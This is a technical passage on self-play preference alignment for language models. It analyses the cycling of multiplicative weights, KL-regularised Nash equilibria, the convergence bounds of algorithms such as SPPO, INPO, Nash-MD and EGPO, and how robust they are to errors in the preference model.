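The table shows one update on the earlier cycle, in which A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 90 percent. The policy starts by giving each response a probability of one third, and η is 1.

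| Response | Old probability | Win rate against current policy | Multiplier before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.400 | 1.492 | 0.301 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.533 | 1.705 | 0.344 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.567 | 1.762 | 0.355 |

C gains the most, although the minimax winner gives it a probability of only 1/7. C beats A so often that it is the best reply to an even mixture. But as C becomes more common, B's win rate rises, because B beats C. Once B is common, A does well, and once A is common, C does well again.

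### Why the current policy circles the solution

The update rule shows exactly how the distance to the minimax winner π* changes. Taking logarithms and averaging over responses drawn from π* gives

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*‖πₜ) = log Zₜ − η P(π*≻πₜ).

In the cycle, π* ties with every policy, so the last term is always η/2. Zₜ is the average of exp(η P(y≻πₜ)) over responses y drawn from πₜ. Those win rates average one half, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Zₜ is at least η/2. If every response has positive probability, the two are equal only when πₜ = π*. From any other such policy, each update moves πₜ further from π*, the minimax winner.

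Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. In the limit of tiny steps, the distance stays constant and the policy moves around a closed loop. If the policy starts as an even mixture, the probability of A varies between 10 and 55 percent, that of B between 31 and 81 percent, and that of C between 2 and 38 percent. At the worst point on the loop, the exploitability is about 0.15, higher than that of always answering B. Near the solution, with η = 0.1, each lap takes about 590 rounds and widens the loop by about 3 percent.

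### Why the average converges anyway

The same equation holds for any opponent π in place of π*. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) keeps log Zₜ at or below η/2 + η²/8. Hence

KL(π‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π‖πₜ) ≤ η²/8 − η[P(π≻πₜ) − 1/2].

An opponent that keeps beating the current policies pulls training towards itself, and this cannot go on for ever, because a KL divergence cannot fall below zero. Adding up T rounds gives

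P(π≻π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π‖π₁)/(ηT) + η/8.

Let D be the largest KL divergence KL(π‖π₁) between any opponent π and the starting policy π₁. With the best fixed step size, exploitability after T rounds is at most √(D/(2T)). If the starting policy is uniform over n responses, D is log n.

Swamy and colleagues state a looser bound that also covers tasks with several steps. After T rounds, their average policy is an 8H√(log|A|/T)-approximate minimax winner, where H is the number of steps and |A| is the number of options at each step. For a single choice among three responses, H is 1 and |A| is 3.

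| Rounds | Bound of Swamy and colleagues, −1 to +1 scale | The same bound as exploitability | √(log 3/(2T)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 0.0074 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0084 | 0.0021 | 0.00074 |

The looser bound implies that no opponent beats the average policy more than 52.1 percent of the time after 10,000 rounds, or more than 50.2 percent after a million. The margin above 50 percent becomes ten times smaller when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

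For three responses, storing the average policy takes three numbers. For a language model, it requires keeping every round's model and choosing one at random for each prompt. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 rounds would fill 140 terabytes. Averaging the parameters takes little storage, but the resulting model's probabilities are not the average of the original models' probabilities. A developer could train a new model to imitate samples from all the old ones, but this would add another approximation. In practice, developers nearly always keep the last model and discard the rest.

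### When one response clearly wins

If the preferences have a clear winner, keeping the last policy does no harm. Suppose there are only two responses, and raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time. Against any mixture of the two, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's, so each update multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(−0.2η). With η = 1 and even starting odds, the chance of answering B falls to about one in 22,000 after fifty rounds. Total regret levels off at about 0.74, so the exploitability of the average policy is about 0.74/T, far below the general bound.

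Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for larger sets. They assume that one policy beats each of the others by more than Δ on the −1 to +1 scale, and that none of the others beats another by more than Δ. Without the second condition, a policy that loses to the winner but beats the rest by a wide margin could do better than the winner while the rest are still common. Under both conditions, multiplicative weights has an error of order |Π| log T/(ΔT), where |Π| is the number of policies. Increasing T from 10,000 rounds to a million makes this bound about 67 times smaller, instead of ten times.

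The bound with the faster rate grows with the number of alternatives, while the general bound grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. This growth doesn't matter when there are three responses, but it makes the faster-rate bound useless when the alternatives are all the texts a model could write.

### The experiments on cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on two problems with cycles. For both, they used a practical version that keeps a queue of recent attempts and rewards each new attempt by the share of the queue that it beats. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on that reward.

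The simpler problem had three options and three groups of simulated raters. Each group had a preference within one pair of options and was indifferent within the other pairs, and together these preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the group sizes, which changes the exact minimax winner, and trained a small neural network for 50 million steps each time. SPO came very close to the right mixture in every case. A comparison method that kept refitting a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. The researchers had tried updating the reward model more often, since theory suggested this might let the method find the mixture, but training became unstable.

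These results give each option's share over the whole run, so they confirm the theorem about averages. They don't show how close the final network was to the minimax winner.

The other problem used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preference rule depended only on where the robot finished. A finishing direction lost to directions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and finishing further from the centre was better, up to a distance of 10. No one could compute the exact minimax winner, but by symmetry its finishing points should be spread evenly around the centre and well away from it.

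In all ten runs, the robot's finishing points traced full circles with a radius of about 10 over the course of training. The average looked right because the robot changed direction as training went on, much as the current policy moves round its loop in the three-response cycle. A developer who stopped training and kept the last policy would have a robot that favoured whichever direction it had reached, and an opponent could aim for the slice ahead.

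### Approximating the update for language models

To apply multiplicative weights to a language model, a developer has to estimate P(y≻πₜ), the win rate of a response y against the model's possible responses, and handle Zₜ, a sum over all possible texts. The main algorithms differ in how they do both.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method called SPPO, independently of the similarly named SPO. It samples K responses to each prompt, estimates each response's win rate P̂ by comparing it with all K, and trains the new model to minimise the average of

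(log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − η[P̂(y≻πₜ) − 1/2])².

A response that beats the current policy should become more likely, one that loses should become less likely, and one that ties should keep the same probability. The 1/2 appears because SPPO replaces log Zₜ with η/2. Wu and colleagues justify this with an idealised case in which each comparison is equally likely to be a certain win or a certain loss.

The replacement is accurate for small steps. In the worked update above, with η = 1, log Zₜ is 0.503 and the replacement is 0.5. But the SPPO experiments used η = 1,000, which in the same example would make log Zₜ about 566 and the replacement 500. Using 500, the loss would have a target for C of e⁶⁷ times its current probability, although a probability of one third can at most triple. Even an exact update with that step size would put almost everything on C in the first round and on B in the second.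 Small steps should prevent this jumping between best replies. In practice, each round of SPPO training was one pass over 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate, which presumably moved the model only part of the way to such targets.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating both the win rate and Zₜ. Their method, INPO, includes the KL penalty with weight τ. Written with η as the step size, its update is

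πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y≻πₜ)).

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Zₜ. What remains is a condition on pairs. Define

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − (1−ητ) log[πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)] − ητ log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)].

The correct new policy makes h(y, y′) equal to η[P(y≻πₜ) − P(y′≻πₜ)] for every pair. These win rates are unknown, but if y and y′ are drawn independently from the current policy, each is a random opponent for the other, so one comparison between them gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of both win rates. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (h(winner, loser) − η/2)² over such pairs leads to the same policy as using the exact win rates.

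That equivalence depends on drawing the pairs at random. With random pairs, two equally good responses appear in each order half the time, so their targets of +η/2 and −η/2 cancel. In the INPO experiments, the team instead generated eight responses to each prompt, ran a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons, and trained on the winner and the loser. They also discarded pairs in which the winner did not beat the loser. Choosing pairs this way gives a stronger training signal, but the result is no longer guaranteed to match the update in the theorem.

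Wu and colleagues raise a different objection to pairwise losses. Such a loss constrains only the gap between the winner's and the loser's likelihoods, so training can lower the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's likelihood falls further. SPPO instead gives each response its own target, which requires estimating win rates.

The penalty in INPO also addresses the circling. By pulling every update towards a fixed reference policy, it makes the last policy converge, although to the solution of the penalised game, which can differ from the minimax winner. The proven bound on the remaining KL divergence after T rounds is

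32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is at least 1.

With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 only after about 320,000 rounds. The INPO experiments used three.

Optimistic methods try to reduce the circling without a penalty. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, much of the same team describe one called ONPO. It takes two steps per round, using the last round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. For multiplicative weights, the two steps combine into

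πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η[2P(y≻πₜ) − P(y≻πₜ₋₁)]).

Under the optimistic rule, a response whose win rate is falling gets less weight than it would under the ordinary rule, so the policy starts to turn before it overshoots. On the three-response cycle, this reverses the outward drift. Near the solution, and with small steps, the policy spirals inwards about as fast as it spirals outwards under the ordinary rule.

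ONPO's theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 4√D/T, compared with 4√D/√T for the ordinary rule. But the algorithm outputs the last policy, which the theorem does not cover. Swamy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the last policy of an optimistic method converges. Those guarantees also require moderate step sizes. ONPO's theorem sets the step size η to at most 1/2, while Zhang and colleagues used values between about 67 and 200 in their experiments.

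### What language-model training lacks

The self-play proof assumes we know the exact win rate of every response in every round. By a standard estimate in the ONPO paper, measuring one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons, while SPPO used five samples per prompt. These random errors can average out over many rounds, and Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO keeps its 1/√T rate even when each round reveals only one comparison. But their proof uses an algorithm called Exp3, whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of options, so the bound is useless when the options are whole texts.

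Sampling also misses responses that the current model almost never gives. If a response would beat the current policy but has a probability of one in a billion, training will not sample it and so has no direct evidence that it should become more common. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in standard iterative training with a KL penalty, regret can grow exponentially in 1/τ because the policy's own updates do not explore enough. To fix this, the paper adds a separate incentive to try unfamiliar responses.

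The proof also assumes that each update can set the probability of every response to every prompt. SPPO's convergence theorem includes this explicitly, as the assumption that the model can represent each updated policy exactly. In practice, training uses a sample of prompts to adjust weights that all prompts share. SPPO and INPO both used a fresh set of prompts in each round, so the model trained directly on any one prompt in only one round. Anything else it learned about that prompt came from generalising from other prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

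The number of rounds falls furthest short of what the guarantee requires. SPPO and INPO each ran for three. With T = 3, the bound √(D/(2T)) is below one half, the largest possible exploitability, only if D is less than 1.5. Every possible response would then need a probability of more than 22 percent under the starting model, so there could be at most four of them. For a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half under the starting model, D is about 139. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.02 against an opponent that always gives this answer would take about 170,000 rounds under the same bound.

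These are worst-case bounds, and a model that starts with sensible answers may improve much faster than they guarantee. SPPO, INPO and ONPO all raised their models' scores on standard chat benchmarks. But the theorem does not cover taking three large steps and keeping the last model, so any claim that the resulting model is close to a minimax winner has to be supported by testing it against strong opponents.

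## What does the penalty for leaving the reference model do to the guarantee?

The KL penalty lets self-play converge to a single policy, but that policy solves a game that penalizes moving away from the reference policy. In the original game, its worst-case win rate can be well below one half, and the shortfall depends on how rarely the reference policy produces the opponent's answers.

### A game in which both players pay

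In the penalised game, each player's payoff is their win rate minus τ times the KL divergence of their policy from the reference policy π_ref. These payoffs no longer sum to a constant. But neither player can change what the other pays, so Munos and colleagues add the opponent's penalty to each payoff, which leaves everyone's best choice the same:

P_τ(π≻π′) = P(π≻π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

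The two players' payoffs again sum to one. A more general minimax theorem covers the curved penalty terms, so the copying argument still works and the value of the game is still one half. The solution, π*_τ, is called the regularised equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model may be more accurate on text like the reference policy's, especially if it was trained on comparisons between that policy's outputs. A developer may also want the trained model to stay close to one they already know is safe.

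At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, which gives

π*_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π*_τ)/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the equation that every algorithm of this kind is designed to solve. The equilibrium shifts the reference probabilities towards responses that win more often. If one response's win rate is m higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^(m/τ). A lead of five percentage points multiplies the odds by about 148 when τ is 0.01, but by about 1.6 when τ is 0.1.

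Substituting the equation into the payoff gives an identity that Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use in their proofs:

P_τ(π*_τ≻π′) = 1/2 + τ KL(π′‖π*_τ).

This shows why the equilibrium is unique. If two different policies were both equilibria, each would score more than one half against the other, which is impossible because their scores must sum to one. Without the penalty, the game can have many solutions. For example, if raters were indifferent between all responses, every policy would be a minimax winner, while the penalised game would select the reference policy.

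On the three-response cycle, with a reference policy that gives each response equally often, a penalty of τ = 0.1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14 to 0.20, 0.52 and 0.28. Exploitability rises from zero to 0.037, compared with 0.004 when τ = 0.01. The penalty weakens the guarantee only slightly here because the reference policy gives all three responses often, but a language model almost never produces most possible texts.

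### Which opponents the guarantee still covers

No opponent can hold π*_τ below one half in the penalised game. Writing out the payoff and rearranging it gives a guarantee for the ordinary win rate:

P(π*_τ≻π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*_τ‖π_ref) − τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the equilibrium's. For opponents with a larger divergence, the guaranteed win rate falls by τ for each extra unit.

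If an opponent always gives the same response, its divergence from the reference model is minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. The table omits the first KL term, which can only strengthen the guarantee.

| Reference probability of the opponent's response | Guarantee with τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^−5 (about 1 in 150) | none | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| e^−20 (about 1 in 500 million) | none | 0.30 | 0.48 |
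| e^−50 | none | none | 0.45 |
| e^−500 | none | none | none |

The omitted term can be as large as one half. A developer can estimate it by comparing how likely the trained model's answers are under the trained model and under the reference policy. If the equilibrium's divergence from the reference policy were 10, the entry of 0.30 would rise to 0.40.

Some opponents come close to these limits. Suppose the only responses are A and B, the reference policy gives B with probability e^−20, and τ is 0.01. If raters prefer B 67 percent of the time, B's lead of 0.17 over an even split multiplies its odds by e^17, but this raises them only to e^−3. The equilibrium policy therefore gives B about 5 percent of the time and wins only 34 percent of comparisons against an opponent that always gives B.

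If raters prefer B 75 percent of the time, B's advantage outweighs the penalty. The equilibrium policy then answers B more than 99 percent of the time and almost ties with the same opponent. The most damaging rare response is therefore one whose advantage is slightly too small to outweigh the penalty.

The inequality covers almost no specific long text, because each one has a tiny probability under the reference policy. For the 200-token answer in the earlier example, it was about e^−139. But raters would probably judge many rewordings of that answer in the same way. If every response in a group has the same preference probabilities, an opponent who samples from the reference policy's answers within the group does as well as one who always gives the same answer. The divergence then depends on the total probability of the group rather than the probability of one wording.

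For example, if an opponent gives only a kind of answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts, its divergence from the reference policy is 6.9. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium is then guaranteed a win rate of at least 0.43 against it. The same guarantee holds against an opponent that samples a thousand answers from the reference policy and submits the best one, because this selection cannot make any answer more than a thousand times as likely.

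The guarantee therefore covers opponents that select from the reference model's outputs or moderately reweight them. It gives little protection against answers that the reference model almost never gives in any wording, such as a proof it cannot produce or an odd format that raters like.

### How Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, begins each round by blending the current policy with the reference policy:

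mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Nash-MD then uses the blend as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp(η P(y≻mₜ)).

The INPO update is the same except that its opponent is the current policy πₜ. The table shows one round of Nash-MD on the three-response cycle, with an even reference policy, τ = 0.1 and η = 1.

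| Response | Current policy | Blend | Win rate against the blend | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.254 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.622 | 0.243 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.503 | 0.667 |

The probability of A moves slightly away from its equilibrium value of 0.20, but the policy as a whole gets closer to equilibrium. The divergence KL(π*_τ‖πₜ) falls from 0.38 to 0.31.

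The proof of convergence tracks this divergence from round to round:

KL(π*_τ‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ‖πₜ) + η[1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ≻mₜ)] + 2η².

The term in square brackets is never positive, because the equilibrium scores at least one half against every opponent, including the blend. The divergence therefore shrinks by at least a fraction ητ each round, apart from an error of at most 2η² caused by the step size. Without a penalty, ητ is zero and the bound no longer guarantees that the policy moves towards the solution.

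With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues instead shrink the step over time, using η = 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t, and obtain a bound on the last policy:

KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

Dividing τ by ten therefore multiplies the number of rounds by a hundred. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds when τ is 0.1, 8 million when it is 0.01 and 800 million when it is 0.001. Even then, the last policy's win rate against some opponent could be up to seven percentage points below the equilibrium's. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their KL divergence is small.

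The bound has the advantage of not depending on the number of possible responses or on the smallest probability the reference model gives any response. Munos and colleagues note that the proven speed of MTPO, a related method, does depend on that smallest probability, which is tiny for long texts.

The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Sampling from the exact blend would require a sum over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' next-token probabilities instead, which produces a different distribution over complete answers. They also take one gradient step per round instead of computing the full update, and choose the weight of the blend separately from τ.

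The summarisation experiments used a penalty of 0.008, chosen from values between 0.005 and 0.02. At the exact equilibrium, and without the favourable term, this penalty would guarantee a win rate of 0.34 against a response with reference probability e^−20.

### Reaching the same equilibrium faster

EGPO aims for the same equilibrium but updates the policy in two steps. It first computes a trial policy π̃, then returns to the current policy and repeats the update with the trial policy as the opponent:

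π̃(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y≻πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y≻π̃)).

The new policy thus responds to where its opponent is heading, which counteracts the circling. With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that the last policy satisfies

KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*_τ‖π₀).

The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.01, reducing the divergence a hundredfold takes about 3,200 rounds for three responses, about 46 million for 50,000 one-word answers, and many orders of magnitude more for whole texts.

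This condition appears stricter than necessary. One step of the proof bounds the effect of the preference table by the number of responses, |Y|, but the table's largest entry, which is at most 1, would be enough. Replacing |Y| with 1 in the condition would give about 1,400 rounds, regardless of the number of responses.

Noise in the win-rate estimates is harder to avoid. When training estimates win rates from comparisons, the bound gains a term of 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ, where σ² measures the noise. Running more rounds does not remove this term, and a smaller penalty makes it larger. With three responses and τ = 0.01, reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 22,000 comparisons per response for each win-rate estimate, by a standard approximation.

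Zhou and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with several of these algorithms. EGPO's best checkpoints beat the reference policy in about 77 percent of comparisons, against 73 percent for a version of Nash-MD that follows the theory more closely and 55 percent for Nash-MD-PG. Another fine-tuned Gemma model judged the responses in both training and evaluation, so the results show how well each algorithm optimises a given preference model, but not whether human raters would agree.

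### Returning to the original game

Zhou and colleagues also prove a result for the original game, assuming the reference policy gives each of n responses equally often. No opponent's KL divergence from that policy can exceed log n, so the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most τ log n. With a small enough τ and exact updates, the last policy's duality gap falls below ε after a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε, for a fixed step size. A uniform distribution over all texts would produce almost entirely gibberish, so an ordinary language model is not uniform, and the result does not apply when one is the reference policy, as in their experiments.

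Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) can start from an ordinary language model. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each stage penalises only the distance from the latest solution, so the policy can move a long way over many stages.

Adding up the identity for the penalised payoff over N stages shows how much this helps. Most of the KL terms cancel, and the average of the N solutions has a win rate against any opponent π′ of at least

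1/2 − (τ/N) KL(π′‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the original reference policy. Ten stages with τ = 0.1 therefore give the average policy the same protection as the table shows for a single game with τ = 0.01.

Wang and colleagues also prove that each stage brings the last solution strictly closer to the nearest minimax winner and that it reaches one in the limit, but they give no rate. Within a stage, each round divides the divergence by 1 + ητ if η is at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to a change of policy. With L = 1 and the largest allowed η, a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 rounds for τ = 0.1 and 46,000 for τ = 0.01. MPO can therefore use a strong penalty to make each stage quick and then run more stages.

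In practice, it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. Their models scored better this way than when the reference policy stayed the same. The theory predicts this, but they did not measure exploitability, and a model that can move further from its starting point might score better even if it were no closer to a minimax winner.

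*COMAL* (2024) uses the same approach and proves that the last policy converges even if each stage is solved only approximately. It assumes that some minimax winner gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the starting model does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar sequence of games to solve the penalised game itself. Its analysis suggests that ordinary self-play may need a strong penalty to converge, and the extra penalty within each stage removes that requirement.

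Convergence doesn't require a penalty, though. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights can converge linearly in the original game, meaning the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

If algorithms can converge without a permanent penalty, the main reason to keep one is that the preference model may be wrong about unusual responses. In the example with A and B, suppose the learned model predicts that raters prefer B 75 percent of the time, when they actually prefer A 75 percent of the time. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium policy still chooses B more than 99 percent of the time. It therefore wins only about a quarter of its comparisons against A when actual raters judge them.

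Raising τ to 0.02 prevents this, because B's odds then stay below one in a thousand. But the penalty depends only on how rare a response is, so it blocks real improvements as well as errors. If raters really did prefer B, the same penalty would still suppress it, and an opponent that always answered B would win 75 percent of the time.

Using the penalty to guard against errors in the learned model weakens the guarantee. Suppose raters are indifferent between a common response and one with reference probability e^−L, but the learned model overestimates the rare response's win rate by δ. The equilibrium will then give the rare response more often than the common one unless τ is at least δ/L. With τ = δ/L, the guarantee against responses that rare is 1/2 − δ, leaving out the favourable term. A developer who wants to guard against errors of ten percentage points on such responses must therefore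 accept a guarantee of 0.40 against them.

Replacing the reference policy, as MPO does, gradually removes this protection. Over many stages, even a small overestimate can change the policy a lot, unless the developer collects new comparisons along the way and uses them to correct the preference model.

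## How much of the guarantee survives errors in the preference model?

Training uses a learned preference model in place of human raters, so a policy that looks unbeatable in training may still lose when people judge its answers. The learned model's largest error limits how much the worst-case win rate can fall. There is no such limit on how much the policy itself can change, and a tiny error can change a third of its answers while hardly affecting how often they win.

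### The largest error sets the limit

Let P be the true preference model and P̂ the learned one, and suppose that their probabilities differ by at most ε on every pair of responses. A policy's win rate is a weighted average of pairwise probabilities, so its true and learned win rates against any opponent also differ by at most ε. If the policy has exploitability δ under the learned model, its learned win rate is at least 1/2 − δ against every opponent. Hence

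min over π′ of P(π≻π′) ≥ 1/2 − δ − ε.

With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, no opponent can beat the policy more than 57 percent of the time when actual raters judge. No better bound holds in general. If A and B tie under the learned model but raters prefer B 55 percent of the time, a policy that always answers A has δ = 0 and wins 45 percent of its comparisons with B.

The bound requires accuracy on every pair because the opponent can pick the response where the error is largest. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, which form 499,500 pairs, and the learned probabilities are exactly right for all pairs but one. Under the learned model, response A beats every other response, and it beats B 60 percent of the time, but raters actually prefer B to A 90 percent of the time. The average error over all pairs is about one in a million, yet a policy that always answers A wins only 10 percent of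 the time against an opponent that always answers B.

For a given policy, some pairs matter more than others. Against an opponent that always gives y′, the error in the policy's win rate is

Σ_y π(y)[P̂(y≻y′) − P(y≻y′)].

Pairs of responses that the policy never gives drop out of this sum, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But training selects the policy by its learned win rates, so the policy tends to give responses that the learned model overrates. The errors that remain in the sum are therefore likely to be larger than typical, especially where the training data contain few relevant comparisons.

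When the preference model's largest error differs between prompts, the guaranteed overall win rate falls by the average of these largest errors across prompts. A model that is accurate on most prompts therefore preserves most of the overall guarantee, but there is no guarantee on the prompts where it is badly wrong.

### A small error can replace a third of the answers

Suppose A and B are almost tied in the earlier three-response cycle, with P(B≻C) = 0.7 and P(C≻A) = 0.9. As long as the cycle exists, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

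| P(A≻B) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 0.500 | anything from 0 to 1/3 | the rest | 0 |
| 0.495 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the probability is 0.495, B beats both A and C, so there is no cycle and the minimax winner always answers B. An error of one percentage point in this one probability therefore changes a third of the policy's answers.

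The old policy still does well. If the true value is 0.495, its win rates are 0.507 against A, 0.497 against B and 0.500 against C, so its worst-case win rate has fallen by about 0.3 percentage points. The loss is smaller than ε because the error affects only the comparison between A and B, and against B it matters only when the policy answers A, which it does a third of the time.

The jump occurs because the minimax winner is not unique when A and B tie exactly, as in the middle row. Every policy that mixes them with at most one third of the probability on A then has a worst-case win rate of one half. The policies in the top and bottom rows lie near opposite ends of that range, and a tiny change in the margin moves the solution from one end to the other. Exploitability changes gradually because both ends are already solutions, or nearly so, at the tie.

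*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "fragile consensus", meaning that a policy relies on slim margins that a small error in the preference model can reverse. The example supports the paper's concern about which answers users receive, but a reversal caused by a small error can lower the worst-case win rate only slightly.

Munos and colleagues give an example that seems to point the other way. Their population has three groups. One group prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the responses in every other pair. If the group that prefers 2 to 1 has a share of 1/3 − s and the others have 1/3 + s/2 each, the minimax winner has these probabilities:

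- responses 1 and 2: 1/3 + s/2 each
- response 3: 1/3 − s

Each response's probability equals the share of the group whose preference concerns the other two, so a small change in the population causes a small change in the policy. Reward-based training, however, always answers 1 when s is slightly positive and always answers 2 when s is slightly negative. Either policy wins only about a third of its comparisons with its strongest rival.

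Both examples are correct, but they differ in how close the margins are to zero. In the three-group population, every margin is about one third when s is near zero, so a small error cannot reverse any majority. The margin between responses 1 and 2 is 1/3 − s, which reaches zero at s = 1/3, the end of the range that Munos and colleagues consider. At that point, the policy splits its answers evenly between 1 and 2. If a few raters who prefer 1 to 2 joined the population, response 1 would beat both others, and the minimax winner would jump to always answering 1.

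Munos and colleagues use their example to argue that the minimax winner is less sensitive to the population than the reward-maximising policy. This holds for this population when s is near zero, but not for preferences in general. Close margins may also be common in practice, because a well-trained model often produces several answers of similar quality.

### How the KL penalty stabilises the policy

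The KL penalty removes the jump, because the regularised equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with the preferences. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, lowering P(A≻B) from 0.505 to 0.495 changes the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C from 0.17, 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.16, 0.62 and 0.22.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that this stability holds generally. They write the preferences as U = (P − 1/2)/τ, so an error of ε in the probabilities becomes an error of ε/τ in U. If π and π̂ are the regularised equilibria for U and Û, their theorem gives

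TV(π, π̂) ≤ C(1 + ‖U‖⊕⁶ + ‖Û‖⊕⁶) · ε/τ.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. C is a fixed constant whose value is not specified in the theorem. ‖U‖⊕ measures how far U is from the nearest table in which each entry is the sum of two numbers, one for each response in the pair. For preferences, it is at least one third of the strength of the strongest three-way cycle and at most that full strength, where a cycle's strength is the absolute value of U(A,B) + U(B,C) + U(C,A). In the original cycle, with P(A≻B) = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, that strength is 7.

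The theorem holds for any number of responses and any reference policy, provided U is bounded, as preference probabilities always are when τ is positive. But ε must again cover every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce, and both policies must be exact equilibria with the same penalty and reference policy. A model trained for a few rounds is not an exact equilibrium.

The sixth powers also make the bound very weak when cycles are strong. Since ‖U‖⊕ can be as large as 1/(2τ), the bound can grow in proportion to ε/τ⁷. The bound rules out jumps in the equilibrium, but when the penalty is small, it doesn't usefully limit how far the equilibrium can move.

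For preference games, a shorter argument gives a stronger result. The earlier identity for the penalised payoff applies once with the true preferences and once with the learned ones. Adding the two versions gives

τ[KL(π̂‖π) + KL(π‖π̂)] = P̂(π̂≻π) − P(π̂≻π).

Both preference models give π a win rate of one half against itself, so the right-hand side depends only on where π̂ differs from π. It is therefore at most 2ε TV(π, π̂). By Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least 4τ TV(π, π̂)². Combining the two gives

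TV(π, π̂) ≤ ε/(2τ).

With τ = 0.1, an error of one percentage point can move at most 5 percent of the policy's probability. With τ = 0.008, the penalty Munos and colleagues used for summarisation, an error of 1.6 percentage points allows the policy to change completely.

When the penalty is weak, a small change in preferences can change the equilibrium a lot. In the earlier case, the reference policy gives B with probability e^−20 and otherwise gives A, and τ = 0.01. If raters prefer B 71 percent of the time instead of 69 percent, the probability of B at equilibrium rises from 27 to 73 percent.

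When training uses the learned model, the regularised equilibrium's guaranteed win rate against each opponent also falls by ε.

### Labels flipped at random

The uniform-error bound can be far too pessimistic when the errors follow a regular pattern. Suppose raters click the wrong button with probability η, the same for every pair and less than one half. (Here η is a flip rate, not a step size.) The recorded preference probability is then

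P̃(y≻y′) = (1−η)P(y≻y′) + η[1 − P(y≻y′)].

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P̃(y≻y′) − 1/2 = (1−2η)[P(y≻y′) − 1/2].

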